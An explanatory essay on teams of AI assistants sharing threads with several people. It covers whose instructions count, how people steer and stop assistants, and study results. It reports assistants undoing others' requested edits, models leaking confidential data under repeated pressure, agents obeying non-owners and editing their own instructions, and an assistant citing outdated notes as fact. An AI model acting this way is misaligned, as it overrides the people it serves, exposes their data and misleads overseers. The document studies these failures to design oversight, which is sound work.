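In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius has coeliac disease and asks the others not to spend the budget on expensive gluten-free dishes for him, because two cheap sides will do. An order that follows his request costs $91.90, which leaves almost no room for changes.

In 94% to 99% of completed runs across the 25 scenarios, somebody had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order. But the request was in that assistant's context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. The order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in context and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't. This is another check-then-act race, in which the change the assistant misses is an unread message.

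The assistants also undid each other's edits. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against the request, for example by removing an item the person had asked for. One Sonnet 5 team made 519 such edits. With written rules, including one against changing other people's items without asking, Opus 5 honoured 58% of requests, up from 44%. But 73% of its runs still contained an edit that went against the request, about the same as without the rules.

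### Why a remedy works in one place and not another

Each remedy that helped supplied what the assistants in that environment lacked. With the shared budget, they lacked someone to set priorities. Every version of a team lead improved the score, and a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not sixteen.

In the hardest release scenario, a lead without guidance lowered the result from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. An explicit order of priority mattered more. Opus 5 teams reached 97% without a lead once every assistant knew which repairs the release manager wanted first. Sonnet 5 teams reached only 67% with this information, but 95% when the instructions also told the assistant with the lowest priority to stand down. Each figure comes from about five runs, and the lead did not have the manager's list of priorities.

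In the clinic, the assistants needed stricter procedures. The most successful instructions told them not to settle for a later date or a waiting list, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to book the patient before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then did better than their coordinators, but the coordinators had not received the new instructions, so this doesn't show that a team does better than a coordinator following the same procedure.

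For group orders, the most effective single change was to make the ordering software block orders from an assistant with unread messages. When the researchers repeated runs that had failed, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of them with this check and 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference, presumably because a lead can also order before reading its messages.

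The unread-message check is probably the easiest of these to apply in Ana's thread. The release system could refuse a rollback if anyone had posted since the deployment assistant last read the thread. In a busy incident, the check might block the rollback repeatedly, so the team would have to limit it to certain messages, such as Ana's.

The experiment is less informative about what people would do, because its users hand over their requests and mostly leave. In the dinner scenario, they tell their assistants not to wait for them. Nobody reads along and writes "stop, that's already running", as Ana could. The clinic scenarios may also favour the coordinator somewhat, because the researchers kept only those in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time.

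In the cases where a coordinator does better, it has every user's request in one context. Darius's colleagues might accept sharing their requests this way for a dinner order, but patients, competing companies or colleagues with confidential work might not. In Ana's thread, a coordinator would need the server logs, the customers' complaints and the power to change the release. The team now divides these among assistants from three companies.

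## Whose instructions count when several people share the thread?

Even if the assistants in Ana's thread never duplicate an action, they may not know which version of the software people want. Ana writes to the deployment assistant, "Roll back to 4.1." Before the assistant acts, Ben adds, "Keep 4.2, the large customer is waiting for it." Both have good reasons, but the assistant can follow only one of the two instructions.

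### Five rules for one conflict

The deployment assistant could apply any of these rules:

1. Latest instruction: the most recent message wins.
2. Owner first: the assistant's owner overrules everyone else.
3. Authority by role: the team decides beforehand who makes which decisions.
4. Consent: the assistant acts only if everyone with a stake in the result agrees.
5. Ask and wait: the assistant points out the conflict and does nothing until people settle it.

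If the latest instruction wins, the assistant keeps 4.2, because Ben wrote last. That rule works in a private chat, where a later message usually means the same person has changed their mind. But Ben's message doesn't show that Ana has changed hers. If she repeats her instruction, the assistant has to roll back, and customers get whichever version someone asked for last.

The owner-first rule is easy for software to apply because the software already has a record of who set up the assistant. But that person may have little to do with the incident. If Ben set up the deployment assistant last spring, he overrules the engineer on duty, but if Chloe set it up, the rule gives no way to choose between Ana and Ben.

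Authority by role gives the decision to Ana, if the team has told the assistant that the engineer on duty decides about releases during an incident. Ben can still decide other things, such as what to tell the large customer. But somebody has to keep the list of who is on duty up to date. If Ana's shift ended at 3 p.m. and nobody changed the list, the assistant will obey the wrong engineer.

Requiring consent from both Ana and Ben gives each of them a veto, which makes sense for irreversible actions such as deleting customers' files. Here, Ben's veto blocks the rollback without his having to persuade Ana. The customers whose uploads are failing also have a stake, but nobody can ask them all.

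Asking lets people resolve the conflict themselves. Ana may not have seen Ben's message, and Ben may accept a rollback if somebody calls the customer first. But waiting favours Ben, as a veto would, because 4.2 stays live until somebody answers. A team that uses this rule should decide beforehand what the assistant does if no answer comes within, say, two minutes.

A reasonable combination is to go by role where the team has assigned the decision, and to ask where it hasn't.

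### When two people instruct different assistants

Suppose Ana tells the deployment assistant to roll back, while Ben tells the monitoring assistant, which can also change the release, to keep 4.2 live. Each assistant has received only one instruction, so it may not notice the conflict. The deployment assistant rolls back to 4.1, the monitoring assistant restores 4.2, and they can repeat this indefinitely.

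| Rule | Likely result with two assistants | What the rule needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Latest instruction | Both keep 4.2, or they undo each other's changes if each counts only its own instructions | Both assistants have to read the whole thread |
| Owner first | They undo each other's changes if Ana owns one and Ben the other | A further rule that ranks the owners |
| Authority by role | The service goes back to 4.1 and stays there | One list that both assistants use |
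| Consent | Neither changes the release | Each assistant has to notice the other person's objection |
| Ask and wait | Two separate questions, which Ana and Ben may answer differently | One question to somebody who can decide |

The owner-first rule works worst here, because each assistant can follow it perfectly and still conflict with the other. Authority by role works best, but assistants from different makers may each have their own copy of the list, and the copies may differ. It would be better to keep the list in the release system, which every change has to go through, whichever assistant sends the command.

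### What the makers' published rules cover

AI companies publish rules for conflicting instructions, but these mostly rank types of sources, such as developers above users. Ana and Ben are both users, so the ranking doesn't help an assistant choose between their instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, authority runs in this order:

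1. root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. system rules, which only OpenAI can set
3. instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model
4. instructions from users
5. guidelines, which are defaults that the context alone can override.

Quoted text and messages from assistants and tools rank below all of these and have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some.

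Under the latest-instruction rule, when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. An assistant that applied this rule literally to Ana's thread would keep 4.2. It might still stop to ask, because it should also consider the intent behind an instruction and disregard any it suspects is a mistake.

A developer can also use these levels to rank people. If the developer's instructions include "the engineer on duty decides about releases during an incident", Ben's message conflicts with a higher-level instruction and no longer applies. But someone has to write that instruction, and in Ana's thread they have to write it for each of the three products.

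The rules on who may approve an action also assume one user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare the assistant to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. Under principles OpenAI added in September 2025, the assistant may act only within what it has explicitly or implicitly agreed with the user, and it should prefer reversible actions. If the deployment assistant has Ana's agreement to a rollback but not Ben's, the requirement for agreement doesn't determine whether hers is enough.

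OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision updates the chain of command, the part of the Spec that determines which instructions apply, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

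Anthropic's rules come closer to ranking people. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 also starts with categories of sources: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), then users. But it allows an operator to give users different authority, for example by putting one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. This role-based authority works only if the operator specifies who has which role.

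### Do models respect a ranking of people?

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, published in April 2026 and since extended to newer models, tests what happens when somebody does supply the roles. In its formal model, one assistant serves N users. User i has a level of authority, some private information, and a utility function Uᵢ, which measures how well an action a serves that user's aims. The assistant should choose the action that gives the highest value of:

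w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a)

The weight wᵢ is the priority that someone outside the model has assigned to user i. The assistant may choose only from permitted actions. It may not fulfill a user's request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, or reveal private information to anyone without access to it.

Suppose Ana wants a rollback and has a weight of 0.6, while Ben wants to keep 4.2 and has a weight of 0.4. If each assigns a value of 1 to getting their way and 0 to the alternative, a rollback scores 0.6 and keeping 4.2 scores 0.4, so the assistant rolls back. If Ben instead assigns a value of 2 to keeping 4.2, that option scores 0.8 and the assistant keeps it. With weights alone, people can therefore gain influence by caring more, or by sounding as if they do. If Ana has authority over releases, the assistant isn't permitted to keep 4.2, however strongly Ben feels.

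The formula doesn't determine who should have authority. The researchers fixed that in advance and tested whether 26 models complied, with one assistant and users that were either written into the scenario or played by another model. No people took part in the conversations. There were three tests:

- **Conflicting instructions:** the model received requests from users with different levels of authority, chose which to accept, and carried those out.
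- **Confidential information:** the model guarded something such as a salary database, which only some of the users were allowed to see.
- **Meetings:** the model had to find a time that suited everyone who had to attend, sometimes by asking them for their availability.

The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. The score for choosing instructions falls when a model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

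| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping information private | Helping authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 95.9 | 57.9 | 64.4 |

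The best models usually choose the right instructions once they have a clear ranking, but newer models aren't always better. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.6, while the earlier Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.1. Models can fail by ignoring people they should listen to, as well as by obeying the wrong person. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 and accepted only 46% of the instructions it should have followed.

Models also followed instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. The score partly depends on details such as keeping a report under 100 words, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model obeyed the wrong person.

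Job titles can also mislead a model. The researchers gave four models a version where the person with the most junior title had the highest authority, and stated that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. An assistant with the same tendency might side with Ben because "product manager" sounds more senior than "engineer", even after the team has put Ana in charge.

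#### Why a clearer ranking didn't always help

The researchers tried two remedies for conflicting instructions. One gave the model a verified register of everyone's identity, role and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. Changes for the other two models were not statistically significant.

The other remedy showed the model only the requests from the users with the most authority. GPT-4o-mini improved by 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B got 5.2 points worse, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that removing the lower-ranked requests can also remove context the model needs. For example, the deployment assistant shouldn't obey Ben's message, but it should know that a large customer is waiting, so that somebody can warn the customer before the rollback.

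#### What it costs to ask everyone

The meeting test is the closest to the consent rule, because a time works only if it suits every required person. It was also the hardest test, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. Its success rate was 85.2% when people gave their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask. Weaker models needed more rounds of questions, and Llama 3 70B often announced a time before it had asked everyone.

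When one organiser spoke for the whole group, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested, with the same calendars and constraints. This supports giving each decision to one person, as authority by role does. But the organiser could see everyone's calendar. If Ana decides without knowing why Ben wants 4.2, her decision may be quicker but worse.

The success rates also depend on the simulated users. When a weaker model played them, the assistants' success fell by 3 to 28 points, so real people could produce quite different results.

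### Keeping one person's information from another

An assistant that serves several people may know things that only some of them should. In the confidential-information test, some users pressed for access they weren't entitled to, and many models eventually gave in. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it had disclosed confidential information in 36% of conversations. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will keep refusing as the conversation continues.

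GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed almost nothing, but it also failed to help many users who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 did well on both counts, so a model can protect private information without refusing everybody.

Privacy scores fell more in group conversations for one model and less for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell 20 points over a conversation with several users, but only 7 in a private chat with the unauthorised user. GPT-5.2's score didn't fall in the group, but fell 28 points in private. GPT-5.2 also helped authorised users 99.5% of the time in private chats and only 60.3% in the group. A team therefore can't assume that an assistant tested in private chats will behave the same way in a shared thread.

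*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example of this problem from the October 2026 Model Spec. A user who has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having answers too obvious to guide a model in difficult cases, and this one does seem easy.

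The case would be harder if Ben had privately told the deployment assistant that the large customer was threatening to cancel. Ana would need to know this before she decides, but Ben might have promised the customer not to repeat it. The assistant could privately ask Ben to tell her himself, which would keep his confidence and give Ana a chance to hear his reason.

Information can also do harm without revealing a secret. *No Attacker Needed* is a study of unintended contamination in assistants with shared memory, where something from one user's work affects the assistant's work for another. Suppose Ana writes during the incident, "Treat 4.1 as the safe version," and the deployment assistant saves this in its shared memory. A month later, after a different fault, Ben asks it to restore the safe version, and it installs 4.1, although three better versions have come out since. Nobody tried to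 deceive the assistant, and Ana's instruction was right when she gave it.

ChatGPT's group chats avoided this by not using or forming personal memories. A less drastic remedy is to store each memory with the name of the person it came from, the task it concerns and an expiry date. The assistant would then have a record that Ana's remark was about one incident.

### Names, owners and promises

All of these rules depend on knowing who wrote a message. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers deliberately tried to break AI assistants, which sometimes obeyed people who weren't their owners. The paper warns against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. The name "Ana" above a message is only text, so the software should check which account sent the message and give the model that information separately.

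The list of who decides what also needs protection. The assistants in that study could edit their own operating instructions, which was useful for setting them up. But if Ana's authority over releases exists only in a file that the assistant can change, a misunderstanding or a lie in conversation might lead the assistant to put somebody else in charge.

Asking and waiting also depends on the assistant noticing that it should ask. *Agents of Chaos* places its assistants at a level of autonomy where they can carry out well-defined tasks but can't reliably recognise when to defer to their owner. For important actions, a fixed list of decisions that need a person is therefore safer than relying on the assistant to spot conflicts.

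The same study shows that the owner-first rule can be flawed even when an assistant follows it. Ash had promised a person whose name it had published that it would leave the server, but its owner reversed this with one word. The owner had every right to give that instruction, but the owner-first rule gives the other person no say.

One rule would give people authority over their own personal information, whoever owns the assistant. The researcher could then insist that Ash remove the name, while the owner decided whether Ash stayed on the server. Letting anyone with a complaint expel an assistant would go too far, since one annoyed participant could deprive the whole team of it.

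### Can an assistant's message carry a person's authority?

Suppose the support assistant posts, "Ben has approved keeping 4.2." Ben may have told it this privately, or it may have misread his message about the customer. The deployment assistant can't tell which, so it should treat the post as a report that Ben approved, not as his approval. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should treat approvals this way when they are passed on by another AI system that lacks the authority to give them, and should check those with serious consequences.

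Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, messages from assistants have no authority of their own either. But this protection can fail if the software gives every post in the thread the "user" role. The support assistant's message would then reach the deployment assistant with the same authority as one from Ana. Whoever connects an assistant to a shared thread has to label the other assistants' posts as coming from assistants.

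In a shared thread, the deployment assistant can check an approval fairly easily by looking for Ben's own message. If he posted his approval, the support assistant's report adds nothing, and if he didn't, the deployment assistant can ask him. It still has to know whether Ben's approval counts for this decision.

The best argument for letting assistants pass on authority is that people aren't always available. Before she goes to sleep, Ana can write, "If the monitoring assistant reports an error rate above 5% for ten minutes tonight, roll back to 4.1." The monitoring assistant's report can then start a rollback, but the authority still comes from Ana's message, and anyone can check what she allowed.

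This fits the published rules, which let a person delegate authority explicitly. OpenAI also clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this matches what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. If the release system returns "run the database check before rolling back", the deployment assistant can reasonably do so without waking Ana. But it should not delete the backups if the system returns "delete the backups to free up space", because nothing in her message suggests she would agree.

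Delegated authority should also not grow as assistants pass it on. Ana has let the monitoring assistant's report trigger one rollback, under one condition. If the monitoring assistant tells the support assistant to request rollbacks whenever complaints rise, the deployment assistant should refuse those requests. Ana also limited her permission to "tonight". Without that limit, a brief rise in errors next month could lead the deployment assistant to replace a newer version with 4.1 while she is on holiday.

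## How do people follow, steer and stop several assistants?

Ana can lose control of the release even if nobody disputes her authority over it. Suppose she leaves the incident thread for an hour and returns to forty new messages. In the latest one, the deployment assistant asks her to approve a second rollback, from version 4.1 to 4.0.

To be in control, she has to understand what is happening, be able to change it, and be able to halt it in time. Each of these can fail on its own:

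- Ana doesn't understand the situation. At 60 words a message and 240 words a minute, catching up takes ten minutes, so she reads only the last five messages. She misses the support assistant's report that uploads now fail only on phones, which another rollback of the servers probably won't fix.
- She understands the situation but can't change it. She writes, "Leave the servers alone and look at the phone app." The monitoring assistant does, but the deployment assistant runs only when somebody mentions it, so her message doesn't trigger it. The engineer on the next shift finds its request still open and approves it.
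- She can't halt it in time. She writes, "Everyone stop," and all three assistants go quiet. But a background job that the deployment assistant started ten minutes ago keeps converting customers' files to the format that 4.0 uses.

### Do assistants crowd out conversation between people?

Ana could also catch up by asking Ben or Chloe, or by reading what they wrote to each other. This works less well if the assistants have taken over most of the conversation.

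The closest experiment put several people and several assistants in the same threads. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, assigned 221 students to nine online discussions about Thanksgiving, which ran for four days in November. Three threads had no assistants, and the other six had four each. After every two human comments, the software picked one assistant at random and gave it a chance to respond. The assistants were generic in three of the six threads and had personas with an age, a gender and a writing style in the other three. All the students knew that AI might take part, but the assistants' comments weren't labelled.

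| | People only | Generic assistants | Assistants with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to another person, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Replies to an assistant, per participant | none | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Participants who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| "Felt heard", out of 7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Fewer people went unanswered, mainly because the assistants themselves replied. People replied to each other less only when the assistants were generic. The generic assistants asked questions in 68% of their comments, compared with 54% for assistants with personas. People also replied to the generic assistants more often, so the questions may have drawn their attention away from each other.

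The share of participants who posted a second time was almost the same in all three conditions, so there is little sign that the assistants increased participation overall. Participants who received a reply within five minutes did usually post again, though, and only those in threads with AI got replies that quickly. People's own posts covered a wider range of ideas in the threads with AI, where their average similarity to one another was about 0.30, compared with 0.40 without AI. With only three threads per condition, a few early posts could have influenced any of these results.

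The personas may have protected conversation between people, but they would be a poor choice for an incident. They used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, often to share personal experiences that no assistant has had. If the deployment assistant falsely wrote "I've seen this fault before", Ana might act on it.

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which also had several people and several assistants in each discussion, found that participants often put their questions and criticisms to the assistants rather than to each other. They felt less social pressure because they didn't expect to hurt an assistant's feelings. Chloe might find it easier to ask the monitoring assistant a basic question than to ask Ana. She would get an answer, but Ana would have less reason to explain anything that isn't in the logs.

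### Are several assistants more persuasive than one?

Ana may be more inclined to approve a second rollback if the monitoring and support assistants have both written that they agree with it.

Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to a group of assistants than to one. In *From Dyads to Groups*, people who discussed a distressing experience with two assistants rated the support 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.83 for one. They also felt more connected to the assistants, which statistically accounted for much of the difference in ratings, but did not trust them significantly more. A second experiment found no significant difference between two, three and four assistants.

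The advantage of two assistants over one may be smaller than it looks. When *From Dyads to Groups* repeated the two-assistant arrangement with new participants in later experiments, the average ratings were 4.91 and 4.82, about the same as for the single assistant in the first experiment. The later experiments had no single-assistant condition, so they can't show how large the advantage is.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) tested persuasion more directly. Each of 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five assistants. The assistants agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. The conditions used the same arguments and differed only in how many assistants presented them.

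When assistants disagreed with the participant, groups of three moved opinions 0.51 points towards their own position on a six-point scale. With one assistant, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. Five assistants were not significantly more persuasive than one, although the share of participants who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3% with one to 12% with three and 20% with five. Participants may have found five assistants pushy and resisted them, but the experiment didn't test this.

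Some of the pressure may have come from a separate host program. Two participants mentioned the host saying that the other assistants all agreed, and one of them briefly felt "like an outsider". A moderator or summary in Ana's thread could have the same effect by stating that all three assistants recommend a rollback.

For questions with a right answer, agreement among assistants seems to matter more than how many there are. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers and made a final prediction. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model.

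Three advisers improved accuracy over one in two of the three tasks, for example from 70.6% to 73.7% for income. Five gave no significant improvement over one, and larger panels did not consistently make people rely more on the advice. But within panels of three, people responded very differently to unanimous and divided advice:

| Prediction | Kept a correct answer against three wrong advisers | Kept it against two wrong advisers and one right | Switched to the correct answer when all three gave it | Switched when two of three gave it |
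|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much more likely to resist bad advice, but also less likely to accept good advice. Following a unanimous panel can be sensible, but less so when the assistants' models tend to make the same mistakes.

People may also adopt assistants' wording without being persuaded by it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and assistants had to agree on how to describe something. People were most willing to adopt the assistants' expressions, and least satisfied with the result, when assistants made up a large share of the group. If Ana's three assistants keep writing "the server fault", Ben and Chloe may start using the phrase too, even though uploads now fail only on phones.

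### What happened when an assistant joined real teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant called Team Agent, which joined the chats, documents and code repositories of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug or scheduling a meeting, and it posted more than 11,000 responses over five months. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. Each team had only one assistant, so any problems could not have come from several assistants getting in each other's way.

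Team Agent was useful in several cases. It suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, and it nudged two people to move to a side thread when they were dominating a channel of 1,500 members. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that everyone had overlooked since a colleague posted it a month earlier. The lead then approved the document.

The assistant did worse when it had to understand what people meant. One interviewee said it spammed threads until the team chat lost its focus. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the language. It also interrupted lively but friendly debates to offer mediation. If it proposed a meeting that neither colleague wanted, one of them had to decline meeting the other.

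Some of its mistakes made work for other people. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, and it left so many comments about supposed contradictions between documents that a group of developers spent much of a morning checking them. Many were only differences between older and newer versions.

Team Agent could also make it look as if somebody was already handling a problem. One interviewee found that when it reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed help was on its way and stayed silent. If Chloe asks for help and each of her three assistants adds a thumbs-up, Ana could wrongly conclude that she isn't needed. A reaction that only means "message received" should look different from one that means "I'm working on it".

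Some people responded by moving sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to private chats without the assistant. This gave them back some control, but colleagues outside those chats could no longer follow the discussions.

The interviews don't show how common any of this was, because Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with positive and negative views. The researchers also work for the company whose assistant they studied, though the interviewers had no part in building it. The cases are still more informative about everyday work than a short laboratory task, because these teams already had habits that the assistant could disrupt.

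### Ways to steer

#### Setting how much an assistant takes part

People can try to quieten an assistant by telling it to wait. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with one assistant. When it was "at the table" with no explicit controls, they had to manage it in conversation, with remarks such as "Hold up, Lisa." They were fairly confident they could do this, but how much they restrained the assistant depended partly on how polite and helpful it seemed.

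With three assistants, Ana would have to make such remarks repeatedly and hope that each assistant correctly identified whether she was addressing it. She also couldn't be sure that the remarks had worked. One user of Team Agent told it to stop responding so much, and it answered "Sure", but the user had no idea where, if anywhere, it had stored the instruction.

A visible setting would remove this doubt. Ana's team could set each assistant to reply only when mentioned, to also post urgent changes, or to contribute freely. If everyone can see each assistant's setting and who last changed it, nobody has to search the conversation for old instructions. Houde and colleagues propose a human-centred approach to the problem in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (2025), which *Exploring Needs and Design Opportunities for Proactive Information Support* (2026) cites in its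 work on face-to-face groups.

One level of initiative is unlikely to suit a whole incident. *ChatMuse* (2026), a study of one assistant in face-to-face groups, suggests that the level may need to change with the context and stage of the conversation. Ana might want suggestions from everyone while the cause is unknown, but only urgent changes once a rollback has begun. The chat service should enforce the setting, because a model that receives it only as text may not follow it.

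#### Moving assistants to the side

People can also control where assistants talk. One arrangement in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* kept the assistant at the edge of the discussion until somebody brought it in. Pairs often developed their own ideas before the assistant recombined them. They could also chat socially without it.

In Ana's thread, the assistants could compare their findings in a side thread and post only results in the main one. That might cut the messages she sees from forty to eight. But the report about phones might be among the 32 she doesn't see, so the team would need a rule that new symptoms always go in the main thread.

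#### Knowing which assistant to ask

In *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), 20 people developed ideas with a group of AI "colleagues" and with a single assistant. Participants chose three to seven colleagues, each with its own profession. Because each idea came from a particular colleague, people could trace it and follow it up. One participant valued being able to see "which one to talk to" when they wanted to go deeper.

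People also wrote more with the group, averaging 105 words compared with 51 with the single assistant, and rated their ideas as better and more novel. However, another model's originality scores for the two sets of conversations did not differ significantly. No other people were present, so the study doesn't show whether writing more to the assistants would reduce how much people talked to a colleague.

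These participants could choose whom to ask more easily because they had picked the team a few minutes earlier. Chloe may not know that the monitoring assistant can query error rates, since Ana set it up months ago. A short description beside each assistant's name, such as "reads server logs, can't see phones", would help her choose one and know what its answers leave out.

#### Steering by doing the work

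In DocuTeam, a system that adds several assistants to a document editor, people can redirect a discussion just by editing the text. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *DocuTeam*, describe how an edit can start a discussion:

1. The person stops typing for two seconds.
2. The software selects at least three assistants, and each rates how much the edited passage needs a discussion, from 0 to 1.
3. If the average is above 0.75, a discussion opens beside the passage.
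4. A moderator repeatedly chooses who speaks next, asks the person a question, or ends the discussion.

The person can also write to the assistants, or add and remove them during a discussion.

Twenty people each did one event-planning task with DocuTeam and another with a version in which they had to start and direct every discussion from a side panel. With DocuTeam, they sent an average of 2.7 steering messages, compared with 5.0 in the other version, and used 12.3 messages from the discussions in the document, compared with 9.0. In interviews, they said they had less need to steer because the assistants were already working from what they had just written.

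Evaluators who didn't know which system had produced a plan rated the DocuTeam plans as more novel, relevant and specific, but not significantly more workable. Participants were no more confident in these plans. Objections from the assistants may have improved the plans while leaving people less sure of them. Some participants also found discussions in several places overwhelming.

Ana's team could try something similar with a shared record of the incident. If Ana changes "Likely cause: release 4.2" to "Likely cause: phone app", all three assistants could adjust their work without a separate instruction to each. But DocuTeam had only one person editing. If Ben changes the line back, the assistants need to know whether he has new evidence or is correcting what he thinks is a typing error. An edit should therefore redirect an investigation but not authorise a rollback.

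### Catching up on forty messages

People ask for summaries of long threads but don't always read them. In a design workshop that Lee and colleagues held before building DocuTeam, all five groups wanted summaries of the assistants' discussions. In the experiment, 18 of the 20 participants barely read them. They preferred to follow the discussion itself and worried about missing something.

Those participants were working alongside the discussion for half an hour, so they had little to catch up on. Ana, who has been away for an hour and has a decision waiting, has more reason to read a summary. But the result is still a reason not to assume that people understand a thread because the software has summarised it.

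The form of the summary also matters. "The assistants recommend a second rollback because uploads are still failing" is accurate, but it would probably lead Ana to approve the request. A more useful version would separate what the assistants observed from what they recommend:

- Observed: the servers' error rate has been normal since 3:20 p.m. (monitoring assistant). Fourteen complaints have arrived since then, all from phones (support assistant).
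- Done: version 4.1 has been live since 3:12 p.m.
- Recommended: go back to 4.0 (deployment assistant).
- Open: nobody has tested an upload from a phone.
- Waiting for Ana: approval of the rollback to 4.0.

From this, Ana can see that the recommendation doesn't follow from the observations. Each line should link to the original message and show its time, because assistants can present old information as current. Team Agent, for example, often cited outdated or speculative notes as settled fact. If the deployment assistant writes the summary, it may give its own recommendation too much weight, so the team might have a program that has made no recommendation write it instead.

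None of the studies above tested this form of summary. A fair test would put an error in one assistant's recommendation and measure how many returning users find it before approving the action.

### Will people read what they approve?

An approval step makes an assistant wait for a person's consent before it acts. Slack Code, where assistants from several makers share a channel, uses approvals for consequential actions, and OpenAI's dots ask before sensitive ones. An approval request for a rollback should show Ana the exact command, the evidence for it, what it will affect and how to undo it.

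A request for approval can also go out of date before anyone answers it. The deployment assistant may have asked for the rollback forty minutes ago, when the servers were still failing. When Ana clicks to approve it, the release system should check that the facts in the request still hold, and require a new request if they don't. If she never answers, the request should expire without the assistant acting.

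The main objection to approvals is that people who see too many will click "approve" without thinking. This seems plausible, but none of these studies measured how often people approve actions they haven't examined. They do give some indirect evidence that people who are asked for approval may not actually use their judgement.

Requests for a user's input can add up quickly. The system that Quan and colleagues tested paused after every AI reply so that the user could respond, let the discussion continue or call a facilitator. A typical session had about 23 AI replies in 13 minutes, so the user had to make a decision about every 34 seconds. This was fine for brainstorming, where letting the discussion continue does no harm. If the three assistants asked Ana something that often, she would have little time for the incident.

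Paying attention may not be enough either. Tsuchiya and Baba had people record their own answer first, then identify the facts each adviser had used, to check that they had read the advice. Yet in the income task, people who started with the correct answer usually gave it up when all three advisers were wrong. So making Ana scroll through the evidence, or write down her own view before she sees the recommendation, may not stop her from approving a bad rollback that all the assistants support.

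One user of Team Agent had to "watch its every action", while another had learned not to trust it and began ignoring it. Neither habit is a good basis for approvals, because close supervision takes up the time the assistant was supposed to save, and someone who ignores the assistant may miss an important request.

The objection is a good reason to ask less often, but not to drop approvals. If Ana has ten minutes a day for them, she can spend 15 seconds on each of forty requests or two minutes on each of five. Querying the logs needs no approval, and restarting one server could follow a rule she sets in advance. The team could keep approvals for actions that are hard to undo or affect many customers, such as converting their files. Even if Ana approves a request too quickly, others have a moment to object before the action starts, and there is a record of who allowed what.

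The number of approvals an assistant needs can also fall over time. Several people Qadri and colleagues interviewed wanted an assistant to earn its independence as a new colleague would, starting with easy, low-risk tasks. This only works if the team separately tracks how well the assistant does each kind of action. Team Agent was good at finding obscure bugs but poor at reading a conversation, so success at one task was weak evidence about another.

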